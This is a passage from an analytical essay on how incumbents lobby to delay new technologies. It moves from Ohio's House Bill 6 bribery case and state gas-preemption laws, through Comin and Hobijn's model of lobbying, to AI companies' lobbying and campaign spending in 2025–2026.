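House Bill 6 became law in July 2019. Its main parts appear below, based on the legislature's summaries, *H.B. 6 Final Analysis* (Walters, 2019) and *H.B. 128 Final Analysis* (Hernandez, 2021).

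| Subject | What House Bill 6 did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Gave them $150 million a year from customers, 2021–2027 | Legislature repealed it in 2021 |
| FirstEnergy's local utilities | Guaranteed them revenue at the level of 2018, a year of high sales | Legislature repealed it in 2021 and ordered refunds |
| Two old coal plants | Charged households up to $1.50 a month through 2030 | Legislature repealed it in 2025 |
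| Large solar farms | Gave them $20 million a year from customers | Legislature repealed it in 2025 |
| Renewable power | Cut the requirement to 8.5 percent of supply by 2026, with no further requirement after that | Survived both repeals |
| Energy efficiency | Ended the utilities' programs after 2020 | Survived both repeals |

Supporters presented Ohio's HB6 as a clean-energy measure, and they had a real argument for subsidizing the reactors, which emit no carbon. New York and Illinois had subsidized theirs for that reason. But a clean-energy goal doesn't explain why the bill also subsidized coal plants, one of them in Indiana, and ended programs that helped people use less electricity. *HB6 Is a Terrible Deal for Ohio*, from RMI, a think tank that favors clean energy, estimated that losing those programs could cost customers more than $200 million a year in savings.

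Opponents had 90 days to collect about 265,000 signatures for a public vote on the law. The attorney general rejected their first petition, which left them only 54 days. FirstEnergy and its affiliates sent Generation Now about $38 million during the petition drive. Householder's allies ran advertisements against the petition, tried to hire away the firms collecting signatures, and in some cases harassed collectors in the street. Matthew Borges, a lobbyist and former head of the state Republican Party, offered one worker money for inside information, and the worker went to the FBI. The petition failed.

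A jury convicted Householder and Borges of racketeering conspiracy in March 2023, and the judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison and Borges to five. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeals in April 2026, and Householder's lawyer planned to seek a presidential pardon (Associated Press, *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House speaker’s and lobbyist’s convictions*, 2026). FirstEnergy paid a $230 million penalty. Its former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and former top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, went on trial in state court over the payment to Randazzo, who died by suicide while facing charges. The jury deadlocked, and a grand jury indicted both men again in June 2026 (ABC News, *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme*, 2026).

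Few other cases come as close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture, because FirstEnergy admitted what it wanted and what it paid for. Prosecutors still had to prove an explicit exchange of money for official acts. Householder argued that the payments were political contributions of the kind the Supreme Court protects, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *U.S. v. Householder*. FirstEnergy might have obtained the same law legally if it had given the same millions to a sympathetic politician without an agreement about the bill.

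The legislature undid the parts of the law that paid FirstEnergy much faster than the parts that hurt its rivals. A court blocked the nuclear charge before customers had paid it, and the 2021 repeal passed the state Senate 33–0. The coal subsidy lasted until August 2025, by which time customers had paid nearly half a billion dollars for it, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *House Bill 15 is a step forward for residential utility consumers* (2025). Neither repeal restored the renewable or efficiency requirements. Many legislators had wanted to end those requirements since before 2014 and didn't need a bribe to leave them unrestored.

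News 5 Cleveland's *FirstEnergy to pay $249M to customers in HB 6 settlement* reported that in November 2025 the state's commission ordered FirstEnergy's utilities to pay about $250 million, and that it later approved a settlement that returned $249 million to customers. The nuclear plants are still running without House Bill 6, although power prices later recovered and Congress created a tax credit for nuclear power in 2022.

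### State laws that protect gas connections

Gas utilities earn a return on their pipes, so they lose decades of business when a neighborhood is built all-electric. In July 2019, Berkeley, California, became the first American city to ban gas connections in most new buildings. Gas utilities and their trade association then lobbied state legislatures, which can override cities. In February 2020, Arizona became the first state to prohibit cities from banning gas, although no city there had done so. About half the states now have similar laws.

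Preemption spared the gas companies a fight in every town, as it had spared Uber in Texas. The laws protect gas from a ban but usually leave builders free to install electric heating, so they harm competition less than the rules that streetcar companies wanted for jitneys.

There are respectable arguments for state laws that stop cities from banning gas. Builders prefer one set of rules across a state, some households would pay more to heat with electricity, and many people like cooking with gas. In November 2024 Washington State voters narrowly approved a measure to protect access to gas, though a judge struck it down the next year for covering too many subjects. But a state could protect buyers from high heating bills by letting cities ban gas only where electric heating costs no more. A law against all gas bans also stops cities from acting where electric homes are cheaper to build and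 run.

Opponents of gas bans have used federal law too. The California Restaurant Association sued Berkeley, and in 2023 a federal appeals court held that a 1975 law on appliance efficiency overrode the city's ban. In 2024, Berkeley agreed to repeal it. New York passed a statewide requirement for all-electric new buildings in 2023, and a federal judge upheld it in July 2025. The state then agreed not to enforce the requirement while opponents appealed, so it did not start at the beginning of 2026 as planned.

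### Where falling costs were enough

Solar panels became about 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s, and wind power also became much cheaper. These lower prices made the utilities' political victories almost irrelevant in some states. Kansas made its renewable requirement voluntary in 2015, after a campaign by conservative groups, but wind now supplies about half of the electricity generated there. Texas has more wind power than any other state, and its solar industry grew enormously without the target that the commission had ignored. Developers' power was often the cheapest available, so they no longer needed a law forcing utilities to buy it.

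Low costs helped wind and solar less where projects needed permission. Wind turbines were as cheap in Ohio as in Kansas, but the 2014 setback rule left few places to put them. Since 2021, Ohio counties have also been able to ban large wind and solar farms from some or all of their territory, and more than 20 have done so. Many rural residents wanted counties to have this authority, so utilities aren't solely responsible for the restrictions.

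A homeowner can usually get permission to install rooftop solar panels, but the savings depend on a credit for exported power that the utility's regulator sets. In Australia, installers charge less than half as much as in the United States, and about a third of homes have panels even though the payments for exported power are now very low. American installers spend far more on finding customers and getting permits. Until those costs fall, regulators can still stop many households from buying panels by cutting the credit.

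Electric heating has made progress despite the gas laws. American manufacturers shipped more heat pumps, which can both heat and cool a building, than gas furnaces in 2022, 2023 and 2024. But a gas furnace installed in a new house may stay in use for 20 years, and the gas pipe under the street will last longer than that.

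## When resistance causes delay, and whether AI meets the conditions

Truckers kept most newcomers out for 45 years and AT&T held off other companies' telephones for decades, but opponents of wind power in Kansas barely slowed it. Individual cases can't explain the difference on their own. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) looked for a general pattern in how 20 technologies spread through 23 countries over two centuries, and concluded that lobbying is an important barrier to new technology.

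They had no records of who lobbied whom, so they looked for the effects of lobbying. Builders of sailing ships had good reason to fight the steamship, which for decades was only slightly better than a fast sailing ship. Mounted couriers could not have stopped the telegraph, however much they spent on politicians. If lobbying matters, countries where legislators are easy to persuade should be slow to adopt steamships but no slower than other countries to adopt the telegraph.

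### When a barrier holds

Comin and Hobijn's model has three periods. In the first, only the old technology exists, and its producer can pay legislators to regulate the new one before it arrives. In the second, the new technology arrives and costs as much per unit as the old one. By the third, its producer has learned to make it more cheaply.

Suppose each unit costs *a* to make, and the regulation adds *t* to the cost of the new technology. A customer gets *d* times as much from the new technology as from the same number of units of the old one. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly extra units lose their value. If competition pushes prices down to cost, the new technology spreads at once, despite the regulation, when

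d ≥ ((a + t) / a)^α

Let a = 1, t = 0.44 and α = 0.5. The right-hand side is then the square root of 1.44, which is 1.2, so a technology overcomes the barrier if it is at least 20 percent better than the old one. A customer with $100 could buy 100 units of the old technology and produce 10 units of output, the square root of 100. The same $100 would buy about 69 units of the regulated technology, and the square root of 69 is about 8.3. If the regulated technology is 20 percent better, its output is 1.2 times 8.3, or about 10 units, the same as the old technology's.

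If the new technology is only 10 percent better, the regulation delays it until its cost falls by 23 percent. Customers switch once *a* drops from 1 to 0.77 for the new technology, because 0.77 plus 0.44 is 1.21, the square of 1.1. A technology that gets 5 percent cheaper each year reaches that point in about five years.

The incumbent also needs enough profit to make lobbying worthwhile. If the new technology is 10 percent better, the regulation lets the incumbent charge up to 19 percent above cost without losing customers, but if it is 19 percent better, that markup falls to less than 2 percent. If many companies make the old technology, competition between them removes even that profit and leaves them little to spend on politics.

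Finally, legislators must be cheap to persuade. In the model they accept a payment only if

payment ≥ 2b(1 − β) + S

*b* is what a period in office is worth to legislators, β reflects their chance of staying in office if they back the barrier, and *S* covers other costs, such as the risk of prosecution. The 2 counts the two remaining periods. If office is worth $1 million a period, backing the barrier cuts the chance of keeping it to 90 percent, and the other costs are $50,000, legislators will want at least $250,000. A company will pay that if it expects to gain $10 million from the delay, but not if it expects only $100,000.

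In this model, the incumbent also has the advantage of being able to lobby in the first period, before there are any sellers of the new technology to lobby against it.

### Testing the model on 20 technologies

Comin and Hobijn counted 12 technologies as having a close predecessor, including cars, trucks, telephones and steamships. They counted seven as having none, including the telegraph, the personal computer and Bessemer steel. A Bessemer converter made five tons of steel in half an hour, while the older method took about two weeks to make 50 pounds. Rail freight had a close predecessor only in countries with canals.

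They then used four features of government to measure how easily a lobby could persuade legislators. Democracy and effective courts should make persuasion harder. Military rule should make it easier, and so should an independent legislature, because nobody can easily stop its members from doing the lobby a favor.

All four features had the predicted effect. The estimates in the table come from a working paper with the same title (Comin and Hobijn 2005, revised 2006). Each estimate is how much more a feature affected technologies with a close predecessor than those without one. Most measures of use are in logarithms, so −0.35 means roughly 30 percent less use.

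| Feature of government | Extra effect | Allowing for related errors within each country | Using only changes over time within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy (per point, 0–10) | +0.13 | Still significant | +0.05, not significant |
| Military rule | −1.19 | Still significant | −0.49, not significant |
| Independent legislature (per point, 0–3) | −0.35 | Borderline | −0.36, significant |
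| Effective courts (per point, 0–10) | +0.09 | Not significant | No test possible, since each country has one fixed score |

The result for independent legislatures is the most useful for AI because it still holds in the last test and few of the countries now writing AI laws have military governments. Military regimes also made up only about 2 percent of the data.

The result for democracy is weaker than it looks. In one set of the working paper's estimates, each extra point of democracy was associated with about 2 percent more use of technologies that had a close and concentrated predecessor, and about 10 percent less use of the others. Under the model, democracy should have a large effect on the first group and none on the second. Comin and Hobijn attribute the difference between the two groups to lobbying, assuming that whatever held back the telegraph or the computer in democracies would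 have held back cars and telephones equally.

The working paper estimates that lobbying accounts for 50 percent of the observed variation in the use of technologies with a close predecessor. The estimate compares a "dispersion" of 0.46 with a variance of 0.9. If the dispersion is a variance, the share is about half, but if it is a standard deviation, it has to be squared first and the share falls to 24 percent. Neither percentage can be converted into years of delay. The 2009 article calls the effects "quantitatively important."

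### Railways in China and cement in Japan

Nineteenth-century China had every condition associated with delay in the model. Its government was autocratic, and boats already carried its freight. Railways were better than canals, but not overwhelmingly so. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that railways cut freight costs by a little less than half.

Railways threatened the incomes of people who owned junks, the traditional Chinese cargo boats, and of officials who profited from shipping rice collected as tax. Opponents blew up bridges, and officials refused permits or made builders use Chinese materials. By 1899 China had 829 kilometers of railway. Spain, with about a nineteenth of China's area, had that much 45 years earlier, Portugal 37 years earlier and Japan 10 years earlier.

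Comin and Hobijn compare China with countries that lacked one of the conditions. Spain and Portugal were about as autocratic for much of the period, but they had no navigable rivers to compete with railways, and their governments gave railway builders tax breaks. Belgium had many canals, but it was among the most democratic countries in Europe and built railways quickly.

The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. For example, boats carried port wine down Portugal's Douro river. China was also poor and fought several wars in these years, and many of its officials feared that foreigners would use railways to control the country. In 1877 the government bought and tore up a line that foreign merchants had built near Shanghai without permission. China is not among the 23 countries, so the statistical results don't cover it.

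Japan's cement industry offers a clearer example of the mechanism, because we know who asked for the restriction, what they wanted and what they got. In 1932 the country's cement cartel made members cut output by 55 percent under a law that let the government control major industries. A few companies with more modern machinery left the cartel so that they could expand. The cartel appealed to the government, which in 1934 forced those companies to obey the limits.

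Comin and Hobijn also blame lobbying under Japan's military governments for the slow spread of telephones. Japan had caught up with France in telephones per person by the early 1930s, then fell behind and did not catch up again until 1960. Wartime destruction probably explains much of that gap, which lasted 15 years after military rule ended.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, acknowledge that the study tests only one theory of political resistance and covers only advanced economies. The second limit matters. Comin and Hobijn (2003), in *Cross-Country Technology Adoption*, describe the countries in their data as ones that turned out successful, so the data would not include a country that stayed poor because its rulers and industries kept blocking new technology.

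The data also omit the years when incumbents may fight hardest. Bell invented the telephone in 1876, but most countries published no telephone figures until about 1900. American cities had suppressed jitneys within four years of their appearance, so a similar fight could begin and end before governments began collecting data. Governments also tend to collect statistics only on technologies that become important, which leaves out any that incumbents stopped early.

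Deciding which technologies have a close predecessor takes a lot of judgment. Comin and Hobijn estimated that the telephone made communication about three times as productive as the telegraph did, and still counted the two as close. Under the formula, with *d* = 3 and α = 0.5, regulators would have had to raise the telephone's cost ninefold to hold it back. Comin and Hobijn also counted mobile phones as close to landlines, because users reported a 34 percent gain in productivity. But they put industrial robots in the group without a close predecessor, although the gain over manual labor was as low as 30 percent in some large factories. Robots are the only labor-saving technology in the data, so the study provides little evidence about how workers resist machines.

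Comin and Hobijn assumed in their model that lobbying only delays technology. They required the new technology to become cheap enough by the third period to win despite the regulation, because they believed that political barriers never last forever. Their data can't confirm this because it covers only technologies that spread.

A technology can also arrive without many people using it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that a technology took 42 years on average to reach a country after its invention. Over the past 200 years, poor countries have been catching up on arrival times but falling further behind in how intensively they use each technology. Comin and Mestieri take no position on how much of this is due to interest groups. But their findings show that describing the effect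 of resistance as "only a delay" can be misleading, because a rule could let a technology in and still keep its use low for generations.

Barriers may also last longer when a new technology needs permission. In Britain before the railways, a company usually needed an act of Parliament to make a river navigable. It took nearly 50 years to extend navigation on most rivers, although moving freight by water cost about a third as much as by road, according to the Economic History Society's *When Political Interests Block New Infrastructures*. A cost advantage that large would outweigh almost any regulation that only added to costs.

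### Rulers who fear losing power

Some people resist a technology to protect their political power rather than their profits. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that a ruler who expected to lose only money could let the technology in and tax the people who gained from it. This would not work for a ruler who expected to lose power, because whoever took over would have no reason to keep paying the former ruler.

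Railways and telegraphs posed this kind of threat because they carried people and ideas as well as goods. Emperor Francis I of Austria reportedly refused to allow a railway because it might bring revolution into the country. In later work, Acemoglu and Robinson argued that rulers are most likely to block change when they face little political competition but could still lose power. Secure rulers have less to fear from change, and rulers with strong competitors risk losing power if the economy falls behind.

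A nervous government should therefore dislike open-weight AI models more than services such as ChatGPT, because it can order a company to change a service but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. China doesn't fit this prediction well. Its government censors chatbots, yet it has allowed Chinese companies to release many of the best open-weight models. Its leaders may worry more about falling behind the United States. Acemoglu and Robinson also thought that threats from abroad make rulers less likely to block new technology.

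### Open-weight models against frontier services

In AI, frontier developers are the incumbents and open-weight models are the substitute. Amazon released one such model, Ergo, in December 2026. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65 percent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much.

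As a rough illustration, suppose these pass rates measure quality. Then *d* is 65 divided by 85, or about 0.76. If Opus costs 1 and α is still 0.5, customers will choose Ergo as long as its total cost is below 0.58, the square of 0.76. Ergo costs 0.1, so a regulation would have to add more than 0.48, nearly five times Ergo's current cost, to change their choice. For a widely used model, an annual audit would add far less.

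This calculation makes Ergo look better than it should, for two reasons. A customer with the hardest tasks can't always make up for a weaker model by using more of it. Anthropic could also cut its price, and the economic model compares production costs rather than prices. Open-weight models are therefore a strong substitute for routine work but a weak one for the most difficult work.

The formula also assumes that a company can satisfy the regulation by spending money. But if a rule in effect bans publishing a model's weights, no improvement in price or quality makes the model legal. Frontier developers that wanted to stop open-weight models would gain far more from such a ban than from expensive paperwork.

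The companies that train frontier models probably have the means to lobby for such a rule. There are only a few of them, so each would keep a large share of the benefit, and they can draw on investors' money before they make a profit. But their interests are divided. OpenAI has released open-weight models itself, and Amazon is selling Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models.

In Comin and Hobijn's model, the incumbent lobbies before the new technology has any producers or customers. Open-weight AI models already have both. Mistral, which makes them, was lobbying over the EU's AI Act before the law passed, and companies that have built products on cheap open models would also have reason to fight a ban on them.

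It is unclear whether lobbies can persuade American legislators cheaply. By Comin and Hobijn's measures, the United States has a democratic, civilian government and effective courts, which should all discourage favors to lobbies. But Congress is also independent of the president, which should encourage them. Their model treats payments to legislators as bribes, but American companies can legally support candidates who agree with them, so effective courts are less of an obstacle than in the model.

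Some restrictions would hurt legislators politically more than others. Few voters would punish a legislator for keeping Chinese models out of federal agencies, and some would approve. In that case, β doesn't fall in the formula for the payment, and legislators may not need persuading. Banning an American company's harmless model would be harder to defend. The conditions therefore favor narrow restrictions, such as those the House committee chairs proposed for Chinese models, over a general ban on open weights.

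### AI against licensed professions

The price gap is larger for professional work, but the available barriers are larger too. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 to review a lease and an AI system can do it for $1. A rule that requires a lawyer to spend half an hour checking the AI's work might add $150. With α = 0.5, clients would still choose the AI if the checked review were at least 71 percent as useful as the lawyer's own. If the rule required the lawyer to redo the whole review, the total would be $301 and the AI would save nothing.

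A single value of *d* can't express how widely quality varies between professional tasks. An AI system may explain a lease very well but be useless at calming a frightened client. People also find it hard to judge professional work, which is one reason licensing exists. Someone who can't tell good legal advice from bad may choose a cheap AI system too readily, or refuse a good one.

Comin and Hobijn's second classification counts an old technology as concentrated only if starting to produce it is expensive. By that measure, professions look too scattered to lobby effectively, since a lawyer can open an office with a desk and a license. But professional associations collect dues, which reduces the free-rider problem that jitney drivers faced. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, and $100 from each would raise $130 million.

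The professions' greatest advantage over an incumbent in the model is that licensing laws already give them a barrier, while the incumbent has to pay legislators to create one.

Professionals, unlike canal owners facing a railway, can adopt the new technology. A lawyer who uses AI to review leases in ten minutes may earn more, as long as only lawyers may sell the result. That gives many professionals a reason to defend the license without opposing AI itself. Illinois's therapy law, which lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork, follows this pattern. Even if the license is protected, junior staff who used to do the reviewing may lose their jobs.

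Delay should be longest where someone needs a professional's signature before acting, as a pharmacist does before filling a prescription. Utah's prescribing pilots needed the state's permission for that reason. Delay should be shortest where people only want advice, because anyone can ask a chatbot about a rash without a medical board's approval.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Most technologies in the study competed with one or two older ones, but AI competes with lawyers, truckers, actors and many others at once. They might form a very large coalition, though it would be hard to hold together because each group benefits when AI makes other people's work cheaper. A law firm that wants to keep chatbots from giving legal advice may also want cheap translation and software. Separate restrictions for each occupation are therefore more likely than a common effort to stop AI.

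Restrictions such as a ban on AI therapy would do little to slow the underlying technology. Developers would lose some customers, but programmers and office workers would still pay for better models, and those models would probably be better at therapy too. Solar panels, by contrast, became cheap partly because governments helped people buy them.

AI is also improving much faster than the technologies in the study. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 23 percent cost reduction in the earlier example would take about five weeks. AT&T could profit from years of hearings because telephones changed slowly, but if an AI rule adds only a modest cost, falling costs may offset it before regulators finish writing the rule.

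But falling AI costs don't help if the rule requires a person. Suppose the old technology costs 1, and the new one is 10 percent better but requires a person who costs 1.3. Customers will pay no more than 1.21 for the new technology, so they would reject it even if the AI were free. Only better quality or a change in the law could end that delay. So a rule requiring a driver in every autonomous truck could cause a longer delay than an expensive testing requirement.

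Borders also matter less for software. Someone in a country that bans a model can often download it or reach it through a foreign website, whereas China could not use Spain's railways. Governments have more control over AI that needs something local, such as a road, a hospital or a court. They can also stop large companies from using a banned model more easily than they can stop individuals.

The most important difference is in how to judge a delay. In Comin and Hobijn's model, a new technology affects only its producers and customers, so delaying a better one is a waste. AI may also harm people who neither sell nor use it, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Cars and traction engines endangered bystanders too, but the possible harm from AI is much larger and much less certain.

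Suppose a safety rule delays a model by a year, which costs its customers $10 billion, and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 2 percentage points. The expected benefit to the public is $20 billion, even if a competitor lobbied for the rule and profited from it. If the rule lowers the chance by only half a percentage point, the expected benefit is $5 billion and the delay does more harm than good. We couldn't determine which case applies by proving that an incumbent caused the delay.

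## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

Comin and Hobijn had to infer lobbying from its effects, but AI companies have put many of their requests in letters, filings and public statements. If they wanted safety rules to keep rivals out, we would expect them to support strict bills or ask for stricter ones. If they mainly wanted to avoid regulation, we would expect them to oppose bills, ask for weaker terms, or ask Congress to override state laws.

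The table covers four developers and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and open-weight developers such as Mistral. "Looser" marks a position that would have left the company, or the companies it invests in, with fewer duties. "Stricter" marks one that would have kept or added duties for the company and its rivals.

| Measure and its fate | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
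|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047: vetoed in September 2024 | Opposed (looser) | Asked for weaker terms, then cautiously favored it (looser, then stricter) | Opposed (looser) | Opposed (looser) | Opposed (looser) |
| California's SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Asked that federal or EU commitments count as compliance (looser) | Endorsed (stricter) | No prominent position of its own | Called it a positive step (stricter) | Criticized (looser) |
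| New York's RAISE Act: signed in December 2025, starts in January 2027 | Welcomed the weaker final version, preferred a federal law (mixed) | Called an early version too broad, welcomed the final one (mixed) | No prominent position of its own | Opposed through a trade group (looser) | Opposed (looser) |
| EU AI Act: duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, some other rules postponed | Asked for lighter rules, later signed the code of practice (looser, then stricter) | Signed the code (stricter) | Asked for lighter rules, later signed the code with objections (looser, then stricter) | Refused to sign the code (looser) | Not a developer, so had no code to sign |
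| Federal preemption: no statute by December 2026 | For (looser) | Against, unless federal rules are strong (stricter) | For (looser) | For (looser) | For (looser) |

OpenAI's 2025 proposal to ban certain Chinese models is the clearest request to tighten rules on rivals alone. None of the positions in the table would have done that.

### State safety bills

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a letter that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision. Meta objected that a company which publishes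 a model's weights can't control what other people do with them.

In July 2024, Anthropic asked California legislators to amend SB 1047, an AI safety bill, by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it requested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though he was not certain of it. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest models, when he thought smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

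SB 53 required much less, mainly published safety frameworks and incident reports. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, noting that the leading developers already did much of what it required, so Anthropic would have to change little. The endorsement fits the congressional staffer's suggestion that large companies may like a law that requires their current practices, but the companies that would have to catch up were mostly large too. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, praised the bill's provisions for start-ups but warned that it could entrench the biggest companies.

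When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic would have had little reason to mention the harm to smaller companies if it had hoped to burden small rivals.

These bills are an imperfect test of the view that large companies seek regulation to keep out rivals, because they largely exempted small companies. A large developer could oppose SB 1047 and still welcome a law that burdened start-ups. The record shows only that most of the largest developers tried to avoid or soften strict rules proposed for them.

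### The European Union

In a 2022 document, OpenAI told EU officials that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not inherently high-risk. The draft AI Act put its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. *TIME* published the document in 2023 and reported that several changes OpenAI had proposed appeared in a later version of the Act. Google also wanted the main burden to fall on companies that used a model for risky purposes.

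The EU's final AI Act put duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and in 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for meeting them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the act.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the EU's AI Act. In November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, and negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on a delay in May 2026. The delay mostly helps companies that use AI in these ways, so frontier developers are not the only businesses that want weaker AI rules.

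### Preemption of state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to support overriding state AI laws. OpenAI suggested giving companies relief from state rules if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and other companies were urging senators to keep the ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times*, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

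Trump tried to achieve some of this without Congress through an executive order in December 2025. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In June 2026, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times (2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call reported that a safety group thought it did too little about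 the dangers of advanced AI (2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

A company's support for preemption doesn't show whether it wants weaker rules. A developer might support the draft's whole bargain and accept audits that few states require, or it might want only the three-year freeze, which would weaken the rules. Start-ups also have a fair complaint about differing state laws on uses such as hiring and lending, since those laws often apply to small companies too.

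Without a statute, the federal government has relied on voluntary measures, much as OpenAI proposed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe the White House's program as "self-policing" in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In October the president created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. But the Federal Trade Commission also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic that month over AI security incidents. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect state laws to continue to differ.

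The record supports the view that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz mainly try to weaken AI rules. Anthropic is a partial exception. It has supported binding rules more often than the others, but it asked for a weaker SB 1047, and its leaked federal draft would have overridden some state safety laws.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The totals below come from those reports, as compiled by news outlets and watchdog groups. The sources include *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* and Raw Story for 2025, PowerMap (2026) for OpenAI's earlier spending, and Fortune (2026) and the watchdog group Issue One for 2026.

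| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.3 million | About $13.1 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $14.8 million | $16.6 million | About $9.4 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | $2.1 million by September | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic | $0.7 million | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown fastest. The company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). But Meta spent about eight times as much as Anthropic in 2025 and another $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

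Published lobbying totals differ because people count different filings. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Alphabet only $13.1 million for 2025, probably because it leaves out subsidiaries that file separately. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the income that outside lobbying firms report to the companies' own totals, which can already include it.

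A bigger problem is that the filings list topics but not positions. Anthropic reported lobbying on AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity, but the form doesn't show which way it pushed. Much of Meta's spending also has little to do with AI safety. In the first quarter of 2026 it lobbied on privacy, encryption and children's online safety as well as AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Most of the money does come from companies that have usually wanted lighter rules. But given Anthropic's record, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

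Bloomberg Government found that the groups with the most to lose from AI have also joined the lobbying boom. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which collects royalties for songwriters, spent more on registered lobbyists than Anthropic did. The record companies' association spent over $1 million and asked officials not to weaken copyright.

### Two networks in the 2026 elections

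AI companies and their leaders also paid for election campaigns in 2026, mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light rules and one national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also large donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has received large donations from Anthropic.

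Anthropic gave $40 million, in two equal parts, to a nonprofit in the Public First network (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reported that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. But the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC that backed one candidate, Alex Bores, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That money could have come from other donors, but a restricted gift can still free money for campaigns. If the nonprofit had planned to spend $10 million of its own on policy education and Anthropic's gift paid for that instead, it would have $10 million more for elections.

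AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. Super PACs funded by Meta also had $65 million ready for state races, and Meta and Google created a $10 million group for California's legislature, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. The companies would still care who writes state laws if Congress passed a national standard, and they have prepared for the possibility that it never does.

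### The New York primary

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him, and groups that favored safety rules spent considerably more to help him. Micah Lasher, another assembly member, won with 39 percent of the vote.

Accounts of the total vary from $21.3 million to $27 million, although they roughly agree on the $8 million spent against Bores. Most of the difference is in how they count his supporters:

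- Fortune (2026) counted $19 million from pro-safety super PACs in general, for a total of $27 million.
- Stan counted only Public First's spending, about $15 million, for a total of about $23 million.
- Sledge used federal election records and found $21.3 million from the two networks together, which leaves about $13 million for Bores.
- Earle reported a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic, which is narrower still.

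Payments from one group to another also make double counting easy.

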